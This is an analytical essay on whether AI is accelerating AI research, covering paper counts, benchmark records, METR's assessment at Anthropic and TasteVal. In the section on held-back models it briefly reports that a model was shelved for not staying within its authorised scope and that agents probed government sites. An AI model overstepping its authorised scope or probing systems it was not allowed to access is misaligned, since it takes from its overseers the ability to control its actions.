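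ICLR's growth is much steeper, but conference totals count a paper each time it is submitted. CVPR accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2026, and the 5,290 posters NeurIPS lists for 2025 are about a quarter of that year's submissions. At that rate, if authors resubmitted every rejected paper until a conference accepted it, each paper would appear in the totals four times on average. If the acceptance rate then fell to a fifth, the average would rise to five, and submissions would rise by 25% even if researchers wrote no more papers than before.

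The number of accepted papers, like the number of submissions, can grow even if quality falls. CVPR's acceptance rate has stayed between the low and mid 20s for years while submissions more than doubled, so its number of accepted papers has grown along with them.

### What happened to authors who used AI

Total paper counts grew only slightly faster, but people who write with AI seem to produce many more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for the social sciences and law). They left out core AI fields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the result.

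The researchers inferred AI use from the words in abstracts. They measured the word frequencies of human writing in abstracts submitted before 2023, and those of machine writing in versions of the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. They then checked which pattern each later abstract resembled. They counted an author as an AI user from the month of the first paper that passed a set threshold, and compared how the author's output changed from that month on with the output of similar authors who hadn't started using AI.

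AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the repository, compared with 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from AI making it easier to write in English.

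Faster writing alone can hardly explain the whole increase, though. Even if AI reduced writing time to nothing, writing would need to have taken 27% of all research time before to allow 36% more papers, and 37% to allow 60% more. AI may also have helped with other tasks, or people may have written up results that they would previously have left unpublished. The method could also exaggerate the effect. The more papers someone posts in a given period, the more chances the detector has to find AI use, so authors may appear to start using AI just as their output rises. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish cause, and that the detector probably misses authors who heavily edit AI-written text.

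Taken at face value, the arXiv figure is still compatible with the small change in the totals. If a fifth of authors each wrote 36% more papers, the total would rise by 7%. If every author did, a series growing at 22% a year would gain about nineteen months' worth of growth and then continue at its old rate, unless the tools kept improving. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so later tools may well have had a larger effect.

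Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 ICLR submissions showed the same reversal. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

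This may be because authors who put little work into a paper also edit the AI's prose least, so their papers are both weaker and easier to detect as AI-written. Whatever the reason, analysts can no longer use polished writing to tell careful papers from careless ones.

### Breaks made by policy

Repositories have responded to the extra papers by changing what they accept, which changes the counts. In 2025, arXiv began to accept computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that volunteers were struggling with a wave of AI-generated submissions. It also reports that review articles and position papers had never been an official category, although moderators used to accept them at their discretion. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers.

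If these papers had made up 10% of submissions, excluding them would immediately lower the total by 10%, or almost half a year of growth, even though researchers would be doing the same work as before. An analyst who didn't know about the rule might conclude that research had slowed.

Even a change with a known date is hard to measure in the monthly totals. Computer science papers fell from 13,732 in October 2025 to 11,386 in November, a drop of 17%. The drop between the same months of 2022 was only 11%, which suggests that the rule had an effect, but the average for November and December together was 19% below October in both years, because December 2022 was much weaker relative to October than December 2025 was. The rule may still have removed several per cent of papers without a visible drop, since conference deadlines move the monthly totals by more than that. *Authors and titles for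 January 2026* lists 10,471 entries, 9% more than in January 2025, counting cross-listed papers in both years. That would be a sharp slowdown in growth, but the list may not cover the whole month.

Stricter moderation can also hide growth in submissions. The engineering repository engrXiv describes an influx of plausible-sounding AI-written papers in its *wrap of 2025* (2025) and says it now declines about half of all submissions. If a repository went from accepting 90% of submissions to accepting 50%, submissions could rise by 80% without changing the number of posted papers. Conferences are becoming stricter too. NeurIPS decided to ask for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, or 12.7% of the total.

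When a rule changes on a known date, an analyst can estimate the resulting jump separately, although it then takes longer for a clear trend to emerge. Changes in moderators' judgement are harder to separate because they have no clear date. Physics Today reports that some 300 volunteers screen papers for arXiv, and one former moderator says he spent about 30 seconds on each. If the volunteers gradually become more suspicious, the paper counts will bend downwards by an amount that nobody can determine.

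### Why more papers need not mean more progress

A paper contributes to progress only if its result is right and somebody uses it. Making papers easier to write increases their number but not the time people have to read them. If the number doubles, each paper gets half as much attention on average, and a good idea may take longer to reach someone who can build on it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Li and colleagues point out that these belong to 372 families of related results, so the same work could count as 722 items or 372. Many, but not all, include a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Nobody will know how many of the remaining 719 are correct until mathematicians have checked the ones without formal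 proofs, and finding out which results matter will take even longer. OpenAI published the manuscripts in its own repository, so they add to arXiv's totals only if somebody also posts them there.

Research on AI itself is harder to check in this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. A count of finished papers would still have included both rejected Opus papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a different answer to their own question harshly.

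Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. In the Cobb-Douglas model, 2.8 times as much code gives 1.3 times as many releases if coding is about a quarter of the work, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. That is half the share Kwa assumed for coding in AI research. The true share could be larger, because 180% is the top of a range. Even so, judging the speedup by lines of code would greatly overestimate it.

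Paper counts can also understate research progress. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret, and a secret method improves the next model without adding a paper. If AI doubled the speed of these companies' research and they published none of the extra work, paper counts wouldn't change. The counts would even fall if the companies hired academics who then stopped publishing. Paper counts are therefore most informative about university research, while much of any AI-driven acceleration would probably happen inside companies.

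### How often a model sets a record

Model releases are at least a product of the research in question. By one count from Epoch AI's data, seven models set a record on the ECI in 2024, nine did in 2025, and nine had in 2026 by early September, an annual rate of about 13. Over roughly the same period, from spring 2024, the index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year. The table shows how many points each record would have added on average if the index had risen by exactly 15 points every year.

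| Period | Records | Records per year | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 7 | 2.1 points |
| 2025 | 9 | 9 | 1.7 points |
| 2026, to early September | 9 | about 13 | 1.1 points |

Records came almost twice as often in 2026 as in 2024, but each gain was about half as large, so the index's slope hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the frequency would have reported an acceleration that the index doesn't show.

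The increase in frequency is uncertain. If records arrived at random at a constant rate, a difference at least this large in favour of 2026 would occur about 15% of the time. The counts also change when Epoch AI refits its scale, because a model that set a record can fall just short of one if its score shifts by a fraction of a point. For example, the September 2026 analysis of the trend contains only seven records from 2025.

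Competition is a likely reason for smaller, more frequent releases. A company with a clear lead can save up several improvements for one big release. If three companies are within a point or two of one another, each has a reason to release a small improvement as soon as it would put them in the lead. The underlying research could proceed at the same speed in both cases.

More frequent releases slightly raise the public frontier, even without faster research. With seven records a year, an average of 52 days pass between them, and the public frontier is typically half that time, or 26 days, behind what developers could release. With 13 records a year, the average gap is 28 days and the typical delay is 14. The public frontier therefore gains about 12 days, or half an ECI point. Having more contenders also raises the top score slightly by chance. With a scatter of 1.2 points, the best of eight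 equally good models will score about half a point higher than the best of four. Both gains happen only once, and Epoch AI partly corrects for the timing effect by interpolating between releases.

By the waiting-time formula, going from 7 to 13 records a year reduces the time needed to detect a change in slope by about a fifth, provided the scatter stays the same.

We can learn even less from total releases than from records. Companies sell models at several sizes and prices, and most of the 60 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's data were never close to the frontier. Releasing a cheaper version raises the count but doesn't improve the best model. Companies also decide when an improvement deserves a new version number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Opus 4.7, and another company might have waited and released the two improvements together.

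### Models that companies hold back

In 2026, safety concerns also began to affect the release record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) announced that the model would first go to a limited set of organisations. An analyst could date the release to that day, to the day ordinary customers got access, or to the day outsiders finished testing it. A difference of a few weeks matters when a record stands for only a few weeks on average. Restrictions can also lower a model's benchmark scores. If the public version refuses certain cybersecurity requests, a benchmark containing such tasks will underestimate what the model can do.

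OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). If the model was two points better than its predecessor, shelving it would hold the public frontier back by about seven weeks of normal progress. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

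Shelving a finished model and pausing training both leave a gap in the release record, but they mean different things for the pace of research. In an invented case, one company always leads and improves by 14 points a year. If it stops releasing models for six months but continues its research, the best public score stays flat and then jumps by seven points. If it stops research for six months instead, the score stays flat and then rises at its old rate, seven points below where it would have been. Outsiders can't tell the two apart until the next release.

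Someone who fitted a line only to the releases just before and after the jump would mistake it for a dramatic acceleration, even though the company had improved at the same rate throughout. Competition makes such gaps smaller, because another company may set the next record in the meantime. If several companies held back models at once, as they might after a serious incident, the public frontier would flatten.

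### Better ways to count

Paper counts would be more informative if analysts counted only papers whose main result can be reproduced. A replication team could estimate that number by testing a random sample of each year's papers and multiplying the year's total by the share that replicated. The sample would have to be large. If half of all papers replicate and the team tests 200 a year, sampling error alone could change the estimate by about 20% from one year to the next, roughly as much as a normal year's growth. Testing 2,000 papers a year would reduce that error to about 6%.

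AI agents could do much of this replication. But if the team used better agents on newer papers, more replications would succeed and those papers would look more reliable than they are. The team could avoid this by using the same agent on papers from every year.

Adoption is a stricter test than publication, because other developers have little reason to use a method that doesn't work. The use of Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 is better evidence of its value than papers about it. Methods in older papers have had more time to be adopted, so a fair comparison between years would count only adoption within a fixed period after publication. With a period of eighteen months, the figures for 2026 would be complete only in mid-2028, which is too late for an early warning. This measure also covers only developers who disclose their methods, mostly those with open models. For software, analysts could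 count downloads or active users instead.

The date a model finished training would be more useful than its release date. If companies published that date for every major model, along with scores for the models they decided not to release, analysts could plot capability against the time developers achieved it. Commercial timing, staged access and safety reviews would no longer distort the series, while a pause in training would still appear as a real slowdown.

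## Whether AI has already changed the rate of progress

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that progress had become "drastically faster" because AI was now building AI. Anthropic's figures that month support the claim that AI was building AI, since the share of research tasks that its models mostly completed alone had risen from about 1% to 26% in half a year. But a company can automate a lot of work without going much faster, so the figures don't show whether progress had become drastically faster.

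The futurist Ramez Naam made the opposite case the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He agrees that AI helps to improve AI but thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the first seven months of the year. Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point increase in ECI corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

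That gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as descriptions of real research, but it is weaker evidence about the rate of progress. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate flat. OpenAI also reported that success rates generally rose over the period, so the flat result is specific to one threshold, 80% success without help. An agent that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its user a lot of time.

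The sceptics also disagree among themselves about whether progress has sped up. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam sees no sign yet of a faster rate. It also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more research money than the last.

### What the public index can rule out

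The ECI gives Naam some support. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

Starting the comparison later gives a slightly different result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of AI systems' research skill, puts GPT-5.2 at 153.5 on the ECI. OpenAI released that model on 11 December 2025, so the frontier gained 13.5 points in less than nine months. That is about 18.5 points a year, or 1.3 times the old pace of 14. But a trend drawn from two models is unreliable. If each score has a standard error of two points, the slope has a standard error of about four points a year, so the scores are consistent with the old pace. A doubling is harder to reconcile with the data, because at 28 points a year Astra would have scored about 174.

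So the public index is compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one, but probably not with a doubling across the whole field since late 2025. It covers only models that companies have released.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic computes its own variant of the index, the AECI, and the two appeared to give different results for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read the AECI chart in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card as showing six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which is roughly on trend.

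A reader commenting on the article points out that both readings use the same data. The outside estimate converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic's chart compares it with earlier Claude models. If a company is three points behind the frontier and catches up, its scores jump by more than two months' worth of progress, even though the frontier stays on its previous trend. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI.

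The mix of tests may matter too. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those where a model works through many steps with tools), while the upper end of Epoch AI's depends mainly on mathematics. The conversion also has an error. Anthropic reportedly set the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the original, at 130, which makes its numbers too high, and the estimate of 161 only partly corrects for this. A full correction would bring Mythos Preview closer to the trend.

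Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation than AI-driven research. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model was about five times as large. He also proposed a test using METR's time horizons, which correlate well with Anthropic's index. Based on that correlation, Mythos Preview should have had an 80% horizon of around six hours, but according to Naam, METR estimated three.

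### Time horizons reach their limit

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure implies a pace more than twice that of the first, but the difference mostly reflects the 2024 break in the trend, since every model in the table came out before 2026. The right baseline for detecting a change since late 2025 is 89 days.

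In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the estimates for the newest models fell by the full 20% and those for early 2024 models stayed the same, the doubling time would lengthen only from 89 days to about 93.

The larger problem is that METR's tasks are too short to measure the longest horizons. METR reported only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours according to Todd. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might get similar results. The 80% horizon could double twice from three hours and still be measurable, but at one doubling every four months, that would take only eight months. The series that many people watched most closely therefore stopped being informative in the same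 months that AI took over much of the coding at Anthropic.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It reports on 11 weeks of work with access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that METR's team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

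METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3x to 3x possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The other estimates show that the result depends heavily on the analysis used.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
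| Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x to 3x) |

The 1.4x is the figure to compare with the ECI, and it is close to the 1.3x since GPT-5.2. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or it may have spent part of the year catching up with them. Either would produce a steeper line for Claude models than for the field.

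The higher figures depend on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the code names Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the public models alone are consistent with progress jumping once with Mythos and then continuing at its old rate. When the internal models are included, the line keeps climbing too steeply to fit a single jump.

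Three more points on a steep line are evidence, but they come from one company and one set of benchmarks. An unreleased model has no release date, so an analyst might date it by the end of training instead. If the analyst dated older models by release, and release normally came two months after training ended, twelve months of progress would appear to take ten, which alone would raise the measured pace by 20%. METR also warns that the index favours work that is easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Both would exaggerate the acceleration.

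METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This counts heavily against Todd's idea that one oversized training run explains it, and settling the point required access to Anthropic's records. METR is much more tentative in attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9x and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2x without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

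It is at least plausible that one cause started the speedup and another took over. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's reasoning that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it lasted. This is consistent with the earlier offset model, in which a one-time doubling of research effort leaves only about a fifth of its extra growth after a year, so something else would have to supply the other four fifths by October 2026. The match with METR's 80% is partly luck, since the model's parameters are guesses.

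Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The evidence that remains public is often the weakest. For example, in informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

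The report is more credible because METR's team hadn't expected a large effect, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Anthropic has also moved closer to METR's view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubled progress due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The benchmark data give a central estimate of 1.9x, with an interval that starts at 1.5x, so they are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold or is about to.

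A similar series from a second company would help most. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had published how its pretrained models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) had improved over time, and had called on others to do the same. Perplexity doesn't capture improvements from post-training, but it doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses.

### A break in research skill

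If AI is speeding up research, models should be getting better at the parts of research that people still do themselves. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, measures how well models do one of these parts, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks, which they keep secret so that models can't train on them. In an example task that they published but didn't use, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with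 the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

They scored the runs in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the model and the expert need for the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares the final scores, regardless of time.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the expert |
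|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), a nearly fivefold acceleration. Final scores from the same runs doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12), so the evidence for acceleration depends on which measure is used.

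Diminishing returns within each run explain much of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model's score is always 25% higher. The model reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its compute multiplier is 4, even though its final score is only 1.25 times the expert's. When progress within a run is slow, a small lead in score corresponds to many hours of work. In the table, final scores rose by a factor of 3.2 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the compute multiplier rose about ninefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, scores rose by a factor of only 1.6, while the multiplier rose another eightfold. Some of the break may therefore reflect the shape of the learning curves near expert level rather than faster improvement in the models.

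The break is fairly robust. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, it fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of cases and usually on a nearby release in the rest. Without the two newest models, 82% of resampled series still showed a break. The lack of a break in final scores is more tentative, because the most likely date for a change there was also 11 December, and eight tasks give little power to detect a modest change. On a related test, in which models predict the result of an experiment before running it, they have improved at a fairly steady rate since GPT-4 Turbo.

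The compute multiplier is the more relevant measure for the speed of research, because experiments use so much of a company's computing power. A researcher who needs half the compute for each result can get twice as many results. If Opus 5.5's advantage carried over to an AI company's own experiments, it would be like having 2.3 times the experimental compute. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.45, that would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast.

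But research skill is an input to progress, and a break in an input can come well before a break in the output, or without one. In December 2025 the best models needed more than three times as much compute as an expert, so a company would have lost time by letting them choose its experiments. Claude Opus 5.0, released in July 2026, was the first to overtake the experts, though its interval runs from 0.69 to 2.33. The break in *TasteVal* therefore can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in October 2025. It could help explain why the speedup continued, and its main effect might be still to come.

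The tasks also suit AI better than much real research does, because they come with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this result is better evidence of what 40 hours on one chip allows than of a gap between models and people.

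### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubled pace would be more alarming if it were self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%, but the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported implies only about 9%.

The 9% is the weaker of the two numbers. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Uplift for staff also differs from an increase in total research effort, which includes compute. If staff account for a third of effort, a 9% uplift raises the total by only 3%, about a fifth of what the condition requires. That is in line with Naam's claim that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger.

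The 15% could be too high, though, because it assumes a return to research of 1. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the required gain drops to about 8%, and the 9% would be enough. If the October polls are right and uplift rose from 4x in March to 12x seven months later, the gain per point was about 13% assuming Anthropic's models improved by 14 points a year, or 7% if they improved nearly twice as fast. Given METR's view of those polls, neither number is very reliable.

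Cunningham and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't use surveys. Older estimates imply that each ECI point makes a given amount of AI labour worth roughly 15% to 30% more. Multiplying this increase by AI labour's share of research spending gives the gain in total effort. For that gain to reach 15%, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending, and its share is probably still far below that.

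Failing this condition doesn't mean that AI has no effect on the pace. Suppose staff and experimental compute keep raising research effort by 1.10 a year in logarithms (3x), and training compute keeps growing by 1.50 (4.5x). In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the ECI gains 6.5 points per unit of log compute, and better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If each ECI point adds a share s to effort, steady growth in algorithmic efficiency then satisfies

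g = 1.10 + s · 6.5 · (g + 1.50).

The table gives rough solutions. They describe where the model eventually settles, and are not forecasts.

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Algorithmic progress, relative to no AI help | Growth of the ECI, relative to no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| 5% | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 9% | 4.3x | 2.4x |
| 15.4% or more | no steady rate | no steady rate |

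A gain of about 8% would double the growth of the index. METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback isn't self-sustaining. If both are right, the faster pace would still depend on continued growth in staff and chips.

*TasteVal* adds an effect that the calculation left out. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, which makes experimental compute about 15% more effective per point. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a fully automated company, where AI directs every experiment and nothing goes to salaries, this would make the feedback self-sustaining for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the feedback is self-sustaining only on the more favourable estimates of what better AI labour is worth, and not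 at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take well over that share at the leading companies, so the feedback probably isn't self-sustaining today.
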